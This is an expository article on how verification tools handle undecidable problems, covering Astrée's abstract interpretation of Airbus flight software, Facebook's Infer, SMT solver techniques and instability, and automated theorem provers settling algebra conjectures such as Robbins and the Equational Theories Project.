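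Some of the changes added new abstract domains. One handles digital filters, which compute each output from recent inputs and outputs. Interval analysis can fail to find limits on the outputs even when they exist, because it does not track how successive outputs are related. An ellipse can describe that relation. To relate pairs of variables, the analyser used 2,600 small octagons with four variables each on average, but only 400 of them improved the result. Reusing only those cut the analysis from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes. The invariant for the main loop filled a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes, far more than anyone would write by hand.

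École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, which is 132,000 lines long, had no run-time errors. The team then extended Astrée to the A380's software.

Airbus engineers could also use the tool without being experts in it. Delmas and Souyris of Airbus report in *Astrée* that the analyser at first produced 467 alarms on a control program of about 200,000 lines. In one routine, it widened too often, which made the computed ranges grow far too large. The developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. Many of these came from a function that divided by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The entries always differed, but the analyser had merged the possible positions in the table. Instructing it to analyse each position separately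 reduced the total to 11.

At least one of the 11 was a real error. The program checked that two hardware registers were large enough before dividing by their sum, but then read them again for the division, by which time both might have become zero. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas describe another justified alarm, about a number whose conversion the C standard leaves to the compiler. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms. Eliminating them matters because Astrée analyses the code after an alarm as if the error had not happened, so a real error can hide later ones.

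These results are strong evidence that an undecidable problem can be solved for large programs that people depend on, but they are narrow. The proofs rely on engineers' limits on sensor values and flight length, and a program without run-time errors can still steer the aircraft wrongly. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may bring back false alarms that only the tool's developers can remove. Programs whose tasks interrupt one another are harder to analyse. ANR, the French research funding agency, reports that after four years a successor called AstréeA could analyse all of a 1.6-million-line Airbus program of this kind, but with many alarms.

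### Refining an abstraction automatically

The Astrée team improved its abstractions by hand, but *counterexample-guided refinement* automates this. A tool using this method starts with a few yes-or-no facts about the variables and treats all states that agree on those facts as the same. It searches this simplified program for a path to an error, then checks by exact reasoning whether the original program can follow that path. If so, it has found a bug. If not, it finds a fact that rules out the path, adds it to the others and searches again. In the example above, an error requires x − y + 1 = 0, which contradicts y = x, so adding the fact "y = x" removes the alarm. Terminator's search for ranking functions follows the same pattern.

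The process may never end. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and a loop adds 1 to each of them as many times as the user likes before the same division. The tool can rule out an error after one pass because x and y are both 1, after two passes because both are 2, and so on. It finishes only if it finds the general fact that x = y. Blanchet and colleagues objected to using the technique for flight software for this reason, and thought that designing a good domain still took human insight. Researchers now also use language models to propose invariants.

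### When an abstraction loses nothing

For some programs, a given abstraction loses no precision. For a set of values S, let ρ(S) be the smallest available description that contains S, and let f(S) be the set of outputs that the program produces from inputs in S. The abstraction is *complete* for the program if ρ(f(ρ(S))) = ρ(f(S)) for every S. Simplifying the inputs first then makes no difference to the simplified output.

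With intervals, a program that adds 1 to its input passes this test, but one that returns the absolute value of its input does not. Given the inputs −3 and 3, the second program can only output 3. The analyser represents those inputs as the interval [−3, 3], which also contains 0, so it computes the outputs as [0, 3] and would raise a false alarm if the result were later used as a divisor. For the inputs 1 and 5, the analysis of the same program loses no precision. An abstraction that is complete for a particular set of inputs is called *locally complete*.

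No algorithm can always tell whether an abstraction is complete for a program. Given any program p that needs no input, we can write a new program that runs p, then outputs 7 if its own input is 0 and loops forever otherwise. The new program outputs nothing on the inputs −1 and 1. The interval abstraction represents these inputs as [−1, 1], which also contains 0, and on that input the program outputs 7 if p halts. The abstraction therefore loses precision exactly when p halts, so an algorithm that could always detect the loss would solve the halting problem.

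Roberto Giacobazzi, Francesco Logozzo and Francesco Ranzato proved more generally in 2015 that completeness is undecidable for every abstraction except those that keep all the information or none of it, and that neither the "yes" nor the "no" instances are even semi-decidable. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) shows that local completeness, which concerns a single set of inputs, is just as hard to decide under mild conditions. It also shows that an algorithm can list programs that together compute everything locally complete programs compute. The list doesn't provide a test for a given program, because no algorithm can always tell whether that program computes the same thing as one on the list.

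Even completeness in this sense does not guarantee a precise analysis, because a real analyser works through the code one instruction at a time. Setting y to x and then z to x − y has the same effect on z as setting z to 0, but interval analysis gives different answers for the two versions.

These theorems apply to one fixed abstraction and all programs. Blanchet and colleagues point out that for any finite set of programs, some abstraction is both fully precise and efficient. This abstraction exists even if nobody knows how to find it, like the lookup table for a finite set of halting questions. In building Astrée, they succeeded in finding abstractions that worked for a whole family of useful programs.

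### Bug finders

Most software changes too quickly for anyone to spend months removing false alarms. Many companies therefore use bug finders, which give up the guarantee of covering every run. Infer, which Facebook uses on its phone apps and server code, looks for problems such as memory leaks and uses of missing data. It can miss bugs, so a report with no bugs does not prove that the code is safe.

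Infer summarises what each procedure needs from its callers and what it may return, and uses the summary wherever another procedure calls it. When a programmer changes some code, Infer can analyse the change without reanalysing the whole program, usually in about 15 minutes. The summaries also let it find bugs that span many procedures. In the encryption library OpenSSL, it found a crash that could happen when a function returned no result because of a failure four calls further down.

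At first Facebook ran Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to programmers, who fixed almost none of them, although the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms. When Facebook posted reports from the same analysis as comments on new code under review, programmers fixed more than 70%. Facebook reported a fix rate of around 80% when it released Infer's source code in 2015, and by 2019 its programmers had fixed over 100,000 reported issues. These fix rates show that programmers found the reports useful, but they don't show how many bugs Infer missed.

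Bug finders can have guarantees too. One part of Infer looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. After giving up on proving that programs have no races, its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real ones. A report from that version is a definite answer, and no report means "unknown". In the year to March 2018, Facebook's programmers fixed more than 2,500 of the races the tool reported, about half of them.

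## How do SMT solvers answer questions in undecidable theories?

Termination provers and other verification tools pass many of their queries to an *SMT solver*, a program that tries to find values that satisfy a logical formula about numbers, arrays or other data, or to prove that none exist. To prove that a property always holds, a tool uses the solver to search for a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the property holds for every value. Many of these formulas belong to undecidable classes, so solvers can also return "unknown".

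### From SAT to SMT

The simplest problem of this kind is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is decidable because a program can try all 2ⁿ combinations of values for n variables. It is also NP-complete, which means that its solutions are easy to check but finding them is at least as hard as for any other problem with easily checked solutions, and no known algorithm is fast on every formula.

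Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver sets one variable at a time and works out which other values follow. Suppose a formula with hundreds of variables requires that a implies b, that a implies c, and that b and c are not both true. If the solver sets a to true, b and c must also be true, which breaks the third condition. The solver traces the conflict back to a and adds "a is false" to the formula as a new condition, or *clause*. It then undoes its choices back to the point where the new clause forces a value, even if that means unsetting dozens of unrelated variables. Without the clause, it could hit the same conflict again for every combination of those variables' values. If a conflict arises with no choices left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

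SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver connects a SAT solver to *theory solvers*, which handle particular kinds of data such as integers or arrays. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, give this example:

```
x < 0 and y < 0 and (x + y > 0 or x * y < 0)
```

The SAT solver treats the four comparisons as unrelated true-or-false variables. The first two must be true. It tries making x + y > 0 true, but the arithmetic solver reports a conflict, because two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum. The SAT solver then has to make x · y < 0 true, which causes another conflict, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. No choices are left, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and checking two cases has ruled out infinitely many pairs of numbers.

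Whether a theory solver can always give an answer depends on the theory:

| Kind of formula | Example | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic on integers | 2x + 3y = 7 | Yes, even with "for every" and "there is" |
| Polynomials over the real numbers | x² + y² < 1 | Yes, but very slow in the worst case |
| Machine integers of fixed size | x + 1 < x | Yes |
| Polynomials over the integers | x³ + y³ + z³ = 79 | No, but an algorithm can confirm every satisfiable formula |
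| "For every" statements about unspecified functions | for every x, f(f(x)) = x | No, but an algorithm can confirm every unsatisfiable formula |
| "For every" statements about functions and integers together | for every x, f(x + 1) > f(x) | No, and an algorithm can confirm neither kind |

The undecidability of polynomial arithmetic over the integers follows from a theorem about integer equations that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. If a formula is satisfiable, an algorithm can confirm this by trying all combinations of integers in turn.

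### Multiplying integers

Many solvers begin with a bounded version of this search, called *bit-blasting*. They give each variable a fixed number of bits and write out multiplication as a circuit, which turns the formula into a SAT problem. If the SAT problem has no solution, they allow more bits and try again.

Two bits per variable are enough to find a solution to x² − 2y² = 1 with x above 1. They cover the numbers from 0 to 3, and the SAT solver finds x = 3 and y = 2, since 9 − 8 = 1. The circuit needs extra bits for the intermediate results. With only two, 9 would wrap round to 1, and the solver would wrongly accept x = 3 and y = 0.

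Bounded search cannot show that x² = 4k + 3 has no integer solutions, because searching up to any limit rules out only the solutions within that limit. The equation has none because the square of an even number 2m is 4m² and the square of an odd number 2m + 1 is 4(m² + m) + 1, so a square never leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A solver can prove this by checking the four possible remainders, which is what two-bit arithmetic with wraparound does. This arithmetic can produce false solutions, but if an equation has no solution with wraparound, it has none in the integers.

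*Incremental linearisation* can prove that a formula has no solution without setting a limit. It replaces each product with a new variable and adds facts about multiplication only when they are needed. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026), in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, illustrate it with the conditions x² ≤ x and x ≥ 2:

1. Replace x² with a new variable p. The conditions become p ≤ x and x ≥ 2, which are linear.
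2. A solver for linear arithmetic finds x = 2 and p = 1. This is not a real solution, because 2² is 4.
3. Add a true statement about squares that excludes it: if x ≥ 2, then p ≥ 2x.
4. Now 2x ≤ p ≤ x, so x is at most 0, which contradicts x ≥ 2. The original formula is unsatisfiable.

This is another form of counterexample-guided refinement, and it too can run forever. Dančo and colleagues' solver, qfn2l, can add facts about remainders, but by default only for division by 2. For x² = 4k + 3, these show that x is odd, which is not a contradiction. The solver's other facts about squares don't help either, because each concerns a particular value of x that it has already tried. However many it adds, the linear solver can always choose a larger x and p. With facts about division by 4, the linear solver could refute the equation at once.

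Other methods come from real arithmetic. *Cylindrical algebraic decomposition* divides the space of real values into finitely many regions. Each polynomial in the formula is positive, negative or zero throughout a region, so testing one point per region decides the formula over the reals. If there is no real solution, there is no integer solution. If the solver finds a real solution that is not a whole number, it can split the problem in two. For x² = 2 with x ≥ 0, the real solution is about 1.41, so the solver considers x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 separately, and neither case has a real solution. For x² = 4k + 3, the splitting can continue forever because the equation has real solutions for arbitrarily large x.

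*Local search* starts from arbitrary values and changes them a little at a time to bring the formula closer to being true. In x² − 2y² = 1, the values x = 3 and y = 1 make the left side 7, and raising y to 2 makes it 1, which solves the equation. Local search can find solutions but cannot prove that there are none, so solvers combine it with other methods, such as MCSAT. MCSAT assigns values to numerical variables one by one, as a SAT solver assigns true and false, and learns clauses from conflicts. *Boosting MCSat Modulo Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic via Local Search* (2025) combines local search and MCSAT for integers, and *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver* (2025) combines both with cylindrical algebraic decomposition for real numbers.

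Dančo and colleagues compared five solvers on 25,444 formulas from a standard collection, with a limit of three minutes per formula. The last column covers a family of 1,100 number theory problems that are also included in the other columns.

| Solver | Found a solution | Proved there is none | Share settled | Number theory settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 12,718 | 6,487 | 75% | 118 |
| MathSAT5 | 11,177 | 5,200 | 64% | 171 |
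| Yices 2 | 10,672 | 5,181 | 62% | 119 |
| qfn2l | 8,377 | 5,709 | 55% | 586 |
| cvc5 | 8,550 | 4,446 | 51% | 157 |

Z3 did best overall. For example, it settled 97% of the 2,409 formulas from the termination prover AProVE. Dančo and colleagues think bit-blasting gives the established solvers an advantage on the largest families because the solutions there tend to be small numbers.

In number theory, qfn2l did much better than the other four solvers because it has better facts about powers. It solved x³ + y³ + z³ = 79 in about 20 seconds by finding −19, 35 and −33, while the others ran out of time. A simple program could try all of the million or so combinations of three integers between −50 and 50 in about a second, but the four solvers failed because their general methods did not suit the problem. All five solvers found it harder to prove that there is no solution, and managed it for only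 seven of the 1,100 problems.

### Statements about every value

Program verification also needs *quantified* formulas, which contain "for every" or "there is". Suppose a loop goes through a list a and stores the largest value so far in a variable ub. The loop invariant is that before pass i, a[j] ≤ ub for every j from 0 to i − 1. A solver can't check infinitely many values of j, so it has to choose a few useful ones, a step called *instantiation*.

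*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how a solver proves that each pass preserves this invariant. The query comes from Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, and the solver looks for a case where the invariant holds before a pass but not after it. In what follows, "new" is the value of ub after the pass, which is the larger of ub and a[i].

1. If the invariant fails after the pass, it fails at some index. The solver names this index k, so 0 ≤ k < i + 1 and a[k] > new.
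2. The solver applies the old invariant to k. This gives the instance "if 0 ≤ k < i, then a[k] ≤ ub".
3. The SAT solver considers two cases. If k < i, then a[k] ≤ ub ≤ new, which contradicts step 1.
4. Otherwise k is at least i and less than i + 1, so the arithmetic solver concludes that k = i. Then a[k] = a[i] ≤ new, which is also a contradiction.

The solver found the instance in step 2 by *E-matching*. Each "for every" statement comes with a pattern, or *trigger*, and the invariant's trigger is a[j]. When a term of this form appears, here a[k], the solver substitutes k for j. The solver also uses known equalities to find matches. *Machine Learning for Quantifier Selection in cvc5* (2024) gives an example with the trigger p(f(x)) and the facts p(a) and a = f(24). The trigger matches p(a) with x = 24, although p(f(24)) does not appear anywhere.

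Instances can create new matches. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give this example:

```
for every x, f(x + 1) > f(x)     trigger: f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The term f(0) matches the trigger, and the resulting instance, f(1) > f(0), contains the new term f(1). Matching f(1) introduces f(2), and matching f(2) introduces f(3). After these three instances, the solver has f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0.

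Without the last line, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver could keep producing instances forever. Solvers therefore limit the length of such chains. When a solver reaches the limit without finding a contradiction, it answers "unknown" rather than "satisfiable", because an instance it did not try might have produced one. It also answers "unknown" if a trigger never matches the instance that the proof needs.

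*Model-based instantiation* can sometimes give a definite answer in such cases. The solver proposes a complete definition of each function and checks the "for every" statements against it. If a statement fails for some value, the solver adds that instance and proposes a new definition. If none fails, the formula is satisfiable. For the example without f(3) < 0, the definition f(x) = x + 1 would work. But a solver that proposes only functions with finitely many values will never find a suitable one, because f must keep increasing for ever. Shah and colleagues note that verification tools usually turn this method off and rely on triggers.

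### Use in industry

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses SMT solvers to check whether customers' access rules expose their data to outsiders. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, the solver cvc5 performs about a billion checks a day across AWS for this and other purposes. This shows that solvers can be fast and reliable on a huge scale, but it is little evidence of how they handle undecidable problems, because the questions about access rules mostly concern text with wildcards and are decidable. If the solvers run out of time when checking whether stored data is public, AWS treats the "unknown" result safely by assuming that the data is public. It may then block access, which can lock out legitimate users.

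Program verification is a better test because its queries are full of quantifiers. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* describes how AWS spent four years rebuilding the engine that decides whether to allow each request. AWS wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language that uses an SMT solver to check proofs about programs, proved that it behaves the same way as the old one, and deployed it in 2024 without incident. The engine runs a billion times a second, but AWS needs the solver only when programmers change the code.

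Shah and colleagues measured how often solvers succeed on queries from Verus, Dafny and F\*, another language with built-in verification. Within a minute, Z3 solved 99.8% of the Verus queries, 98.0% of the Dafny queries and 97.8% of the F\* queries. Shah and colleagues point out that these figures are inflated because the queries come from finished projects whose programmers used Z3. If Z3 had failed on a query, the programmers would have rewritten the code or the proof until it succeeded, so the figures do not show how often Z3 fails on a first attempt.

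Other solvers did not have this advantage. On Verus queries from four recent projects, cvc5 solved 95.3%, Sundance 90.2% and Alt-Ergo 82.8%. Each solved between 69% and 74% of Dafny queries and between 54% and 60% of F\* queries. The test left out queries with features that Sundance does not support, including multiplication of variables. These made up less than a tenth of the total.

Shah and colleagues' solver, Sundance, has about 13,600 lines of code, compared with 519,000 for Z3. It uses simple trigger matching and few heuristics, so its results suggest that most of these queries have fairly simple proofs. It also outputs a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer. A separate program checked these proofs and confirmed all but one, on which it ran out of time.

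### Proofs that break after trivial edits

A proof can stop working because a programmer renamed a variable. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured this *instability* on 17,043 queries from six verification projects. It made variants of each query by reordering statements, renaming symbols or changing the solver's random seed, none of which affects the correct answer. It classed a query as unstable if Z3 proved between roughly 5% and 95% of the variants. The latest version of Z3 was unstable on 2.6% of the queries, and on 5.0% in the worst project. In the two projects for which the paper compares time limits, raising the limit from 60 to 150 seconds hardly changed the share of unstable queries. The rate during development is probably higher, since programmers usually fix the most unstable proofs before they publish a project.

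These failures come from the order in which the solver searches, not from undecidability. If a solver proves one variant within a minute, a short proof exists for all of them. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable in one version of Z3 and unstable in a later one. They traced 115 of these to a single change that added eight lines of code, deleted two, and altered how Z3 ordered the parts of "or" statements. Shah and colleagues report that a more recent Z3 upgrade broke proofs in Verus's standard library, its tests and six other projects.

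Instability also affects queries where undecidability is not an issue. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 variants of queries from other sources, including bounded model checkers, which build finite models of programs. Z3 was unstable on 8% of randomly chosen queries from these model checkers and on 29% of the hard ones. Staying within a decidable class may still help. Two projects in the Mariposa study verified versions of the same security software. On comparable features, 4.3% of queries from the Dafny version were unstable, compared with 0.5% from a version restricted to decidable logic, although the versions also differed in other ways.

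Irrelevant information is a common cause of instability. A query may contain thousands of quantified formulas that describe the programming language and other parts of the program, and any of them can lead the solver to generate useless instances. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya et al.) attributes 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant context. Its tool, Shake, removes some of this context and reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah et al.) compared the instances that solvers produced in successful and failed runs of 615 unstable queries. In 61% of the queries, a single quantified formula caused the instability. The paper's tool repaired 70% of the queries, usually by removing one formula or adding the instances that the proof needed.

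In 2025 Cebeci and colleagues investigated 11 unstable queries by hand and found a fixable cause for each. Six were unstable because of bugs in Z3, two because of unsuitable settings, and three because of triggers that did not work as users expected. The sample was small and not random, but it supports their conjecture that most of the instability users see is an engineering problem.

Their 2026 paper fixes another cause, which lies in how the solver limits chains of instances. Verification tools can give a larger weight to a formula that produces many new terms, so that it uses up more of the limit. Suppose the limit is 3, and the solver can reach f(2) either in one step of weight 3 or in two steps of weight 1. If it records a depth of 2 for f(2), it can take one more step of weight 1 to f(3) and finish the proof, but if it records 3, it has to stop and answer "unknown". In older versions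 of Z3, the recorded depth could depend on which route the solver took first. Z3 5.0 records the depth of the route with the lower total weight.

Cebeci and colleagues tested the change on 5,500 variants of 55 queries, most of which earlier work had found unstable. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts only fell from 1,813 to 1,779, so Z3 still failed on about a third of the variants.

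## How have automated theorem provers settled open conjectures?

SMT solvers often fail on "for every" statements because they have to guess which values to try. Automated theorem provers are built for such statements, and they have settled several conjectures, mostly in algebra, that had been open for decades.

These provers work in first-order logic, which builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", and from symbols for functions and relations. A statement is *valid* if it is true whatever its symbols stand for. A conjecture follows from some axioms when the statement "if the axioms hold, then the conjecture holds" is valid.

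In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem, which states that every valid first-order statement has a finite proof. Validity is therefore semi-decidable. A program that searches through all possible proofs will find one if the statement is valid, provided the search is *fair*, meaning it never puts off a possible step for ever. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that no algorithm decides validity. Turing wrote the rules of a machine as first-order axioms, so a method for deciding validity would also decide whether the machine ever prints a given symbol. Any sound and fair search must therefore run for ever on some invalid statements.

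The completeness theorem does not conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A statement independent of some axioms is true under some interpretations that satisfy those axioms and false under others. It therefore does not follow from the axioms, so the completeness theorem does not imply that it has a proof.

### Searching for a contradiction

Most provers work by *refutation*. They assume the conjecture is false and look for a contradiction. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) gives a small example. The axioms are a = b and, for every x, f(x) = x. The conjecture is h(f(b), a) = h(a, f(b)).

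1. Assume the opposite: h(f(b), a) ≠ h(a, f(b)).
2. Use the second axiom to replace f(b) with b. This gives h(b, a) ≠ h(a, b).
3. Use the first axiom to replace b with a. This gives h(a, a) ≠ h(a, a), which is a contradiction.

If the conjecture is about every x, its negation is that some x is an exception. The prover gives the exception a name, called a Skolem constant, and makes inferences about it.

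Step 2 works because x can stand for b. *Unification* finds the most general way to make two expressions identical. For example, h(a, y) and h(x, b) become identical if x is a and y is b. E-matching, which SMT solvers use, only fills in values that already appear in the query. By contrast, unification can fill in variables in both expressions, so a prover can combine two "for every" statements into a third that still covers infinitely many cases.

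*Resolution*, which John Alan Robinson introduced in 1965, applies this to clauses, statements joined by "or". From "C or L" and "D or not L", it derives "C or D", because L is either true or false. For example, "n is not divisible by 4, or n is even" and "12 is divisible by 4" together give "12 is even". *Superposition* adds a rule that uses one equation to rewrite part of another, but only to replace larger expressions with smaller ones in a fixed well-founded order. This restriction removes many useless steps, and the prover can still reach a contradiction whenever there is one.

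The number of clauses grows very quickly, so the prover needs a systematic way to go through them. Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues (2025), in *The Vampire Diary*, describe how this works in Vampire, which proved more problems than any rival in every division of CASC-J12, a world championship for provers. Vampire keeps a set of active clauses, which it has already combined with one another, and a set of passive clauses, which are waiting. The *given-clause loop* repeats these steps:

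1. Choose one passive clause and make it active.
2. Combine it with itself and with every other active clause in all the ways that the rules allow.
3. Simplify the results, discard those that follow from simpler clauses, and add the rest to the passive set.

The loop ends with a proof if it derives a contradiction. If it runs out of passive clauses first, the prover has reached *saturation*. If the prover's rules are complete, saturation shows that no contradiction exists, so the conjecture does not follow from the axioms.

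### Knuth–Bendix completion

Superposition grew out of a method that Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published in 1970 for turning equations into rewriting rules. Once the rules are complete, a program can test whether two expressions are equal by simplifying both as far as possible and comparing the results.

1. Turn it into a rule that shortens expressions: f(f(x)) → g(x).
2. Look for an expression that the rule can rewrite in two overlapping places. In f(f(f(x))), rewriting the outer two f's gives g(f(x)), and rewriting the inner two gives f(g(x)). These results must be equal, but the rule cannot simplify either of them. They form a *critical pair*.
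3. Add a rule that joins them: f(g(x)) → g(f(x)).
4. Check the overlap that this creates. In f(f(g(x))), the first rule gives g(g(x)). The second gives f(g(f(x))), then g(f(f(x))), which the first rule turns into g(g(x)). The results agree, and there are no other overlaps to check.

These two rules are enough to decide whether the equation makes any two expressions equal. The expression f(g(f(a))) simplifies to g(g(a)), so the two are equal. But f(g(a)) simplifies only to g(f(a)), so the equation does not make it equal to g(g(a)). Simplification always stops because the first rule shortens the expression and the second keeps its length but moves a g outwards.

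Completion can also go on producing rules forever. Some equations, such as x·y = y·x, cause a different problem, because a rule that turned x·y into y·x would swap x and y endlessly. Newer provers, such as Twee, keep this equation without a fixed direction and apply it only when the result is lower in their order. If a comes before b, they turn b·a into a·b but never the reverse.

### Finding counterexamples

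A tool can show that a conjecture does not follow from the axioms by finding a counterexample. For instance, a single multiplication table is enough to prove that the commutative law x·y = y·x does not imply the associative law (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). A *finite model finder* looks for such a table with one element, then two, and so on. Many finders turn the search at each size into a SAT problem, with a true-or-false variable for each possible entry.

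With one element, the commutative and associative laws both hold. With the elements 0 and 1, the finder can set 1·1 to 0 and the other three products to 1. This operation is commutative but not associative, since (0·0)·1 = 1·1 = 0, while 0·(0·1) = 0·1 = 1.

There are 16 possible tables with two elements and 10¹⁰⁰ with ten. Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) report in *Case Study* that the search usually becomes too large above about 20 elements. More fundamentally, some false conjectures have only infinite counterexamples. On these, a prover and a model finder running side by side can both search forever, as Wang's pair of searches for tilings can.

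Saturation can sometimes settle these cases. Janota and colleagues explain that when a prover saturates on a problem made of equations, its clauses work like a completed set of rewriting rules, and the fully simplified expressions are the elements of a counterexample, which may be infinite. They certified 261 such counterexamples with separate checking programs.

### The Robbins conjecture and other algebra

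The best-known conjecture that a prover has settled concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define it: the commutative and associative laws for +, and

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

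n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Robbins, Huntington, and later Alfred Tarski and his students worked on the Robbins conjecture without settling it. In the early 1980s Steve Winker showed that it was enough to prove that every Robbins algebra has elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune's prover EQP found that proof in 1996. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory, and a separate program checked a version of the proof.

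EQP had human help. Winker had supplied an easier statement to prove, and Mathesis Universalis (1997) quotes McCune's description of making many runs, studying the output and adjusting the search settings.

Provers have also found short axioms for algebraic systems. In 1952 Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann found a single equation, with eight divisions, that defines groups. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, searched for others among the 298 million equations with at most eight divisions. Simple tests and counterexamples ruled out all but 213. The prover Prover9 showed that 179 of these define groups, and further work showed that another 21 do so at least for finite structures. The other 13 remained unsettled after runs of up to ten hours each. One of the proofs depended on a step that took several hours to find at first, but only 0.2 seconds after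 the researchers found better settings.

Provers have also succeeded in the theory of loops, which resemble groups but need not obey the associative law. Phillips and Stanovský, in *ATP in Loop Theory*, count 21 papers with results that provers helped to obtain, including solutions to several longstanding problems. *Ken Kunen* (2011), an account by one of Kunen's collaborators, describes how in one case the prover Otter confirmed a conjecture by Richard Bruck and Lowell Paige that had been dormant for many years. Kunen sent the result in an email titled "An ugly proof". The mathematicians then translated the proof by working backwards until they reached results that Bruck and Paige had already published.

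Phillips and Stanovský's *Automated Theorem Proving in Algebra* tested five provers on 80 problems about loops and related structures. At least one prover solved 71 of them, but only 38 were solved by every prover, so it helps to try several. The success rate is weak evidence of how provers would do on new conjectures, because the problems came from work in which provers had already succeeded.

### The Equational Theories Project

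In September 2024 Terence Tao launched a project to determine which simple algebraic laws imply which others. It covered the 4,694 laws that use a single operation at most four times. For example, x·y = z·w implies x·y = y·x, because it makes all products equal. Checking whether each law implies each of the others meant settling 22,028,942 questions, all from an undecidable class. The project settled the last of them on 14 April 2025, and the proof checker Lean verified the results.

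About 8.2 million of the implications are true. Bolan and colleagues needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of them, since the rest follow by chaining implications or reversing the order of multiplication. Automated provers could supply all of these direct proofs.

The 13.9 million false implications took more work. Small tables and simple formulas such as x·y = ax + by refuted most of them. By 16 October, three weeks after the launch, only 362 questions were left, but these took another six months. People had to devise special constructions for about two dozen, and the hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

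One method was to build an infinite table greedily. People began with a few entries that broke the second law, then found rules for filling in any missing entry without breaking the first law. Repeating this forever completes the table. Finding suitable rules was the difficult part.

*Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) later tested how far a single prover could get. Vampire attempted every question separately, without chaining. It proved all the true implications and refuted all but 1,062 of the false ones, settling 99.995% of the questions. Its first two passes, each limited to a fraction of a second per question, settled 99.9%. Only 310 of the 1,062 failures require an infinite counterexample, so in most of the other cases Vampire missed a finite one.

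The provers' proofs were often hard to follow. Tao challenged people to improve on a 62-step proof by Vampire, and Kondylidou and colleagues reduced it to 20 steps by combining pieces from Vampire and Twee.

Language models contributed little. Participants used them mainly to write code for the project's websites and to autocomplete Lean proofs. ChatGPT did guess a complete set of rewriting rules for one law, which settled every implication from that law. Bolan and colleagues found that on most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing useful that people had not already proposed. A small neural network predicted the answers with 99.7% accuracy, but that still amounts to about 66,000 errors, and it produced no proofs.

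The project also asked which implications hold for all *finite* tables. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) reports that one question, along with its mirror image, was still open in March 2026: does x = y·(x·((y·x)·y)) imply x = ((x·x)·x)·x? An infinite counterexample exists, but the Equational Theories Project's *Equation 677* proves that no finite counterexample has the form x·y = ax + by + c. A program can refute any false implication about finite tables by trying every table in turn, but no known search is guaranteed to prove every true one.

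### Learning which clause to choose

A prover's speed depends heavily on which passive clause it chooses next. Traditional rules mostly pick short clauses, and occasionally an old one to keep the search fair. Vampire has more than 200 options, and Bártek and colleagues report that even experts often fail to predict which settings will work. Vampire therefore runs a *schedule* of many strategies, each for a limited time. *A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (2024) describes how to build a schedule greedily by adding, at each stage, the strategy that solves the most new problems per unit of extra running time.

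A neural network can replace the hand-written rule for choosing clauses. In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) trained one on Vampire's successful searches, and it solved 20% more unseen problems than the strategy it first learned from. The network scores each clause, and training raises the scores of clauses that ended up in a proof above those of the other clauses available at the time. A bad score can waste time or delay a necessary clause indefinitely, but it cannot make a proof wrong.

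Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, tested this method on problems from three proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written by people. Vampire had about 12 seconds for each problem. The table shows how many of 5,000 unseen problems it solved.

| Source of problems | Ordinary strategy | With trained network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101% |
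| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 | 25% |
| Coq | 399 | 772 | 93% |

These networks did not learn a general skill in proving theorems. With one exception, a network trained on one collection did worse on the others than Vampire's ordinary strategy, and the exception disappeared when the researchers removed problems from a source the two collections shared. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mainly learn to handle the way each collection encodes its problems. A single network trained on all the collections did almost as well on each as the network trained only on that collection.

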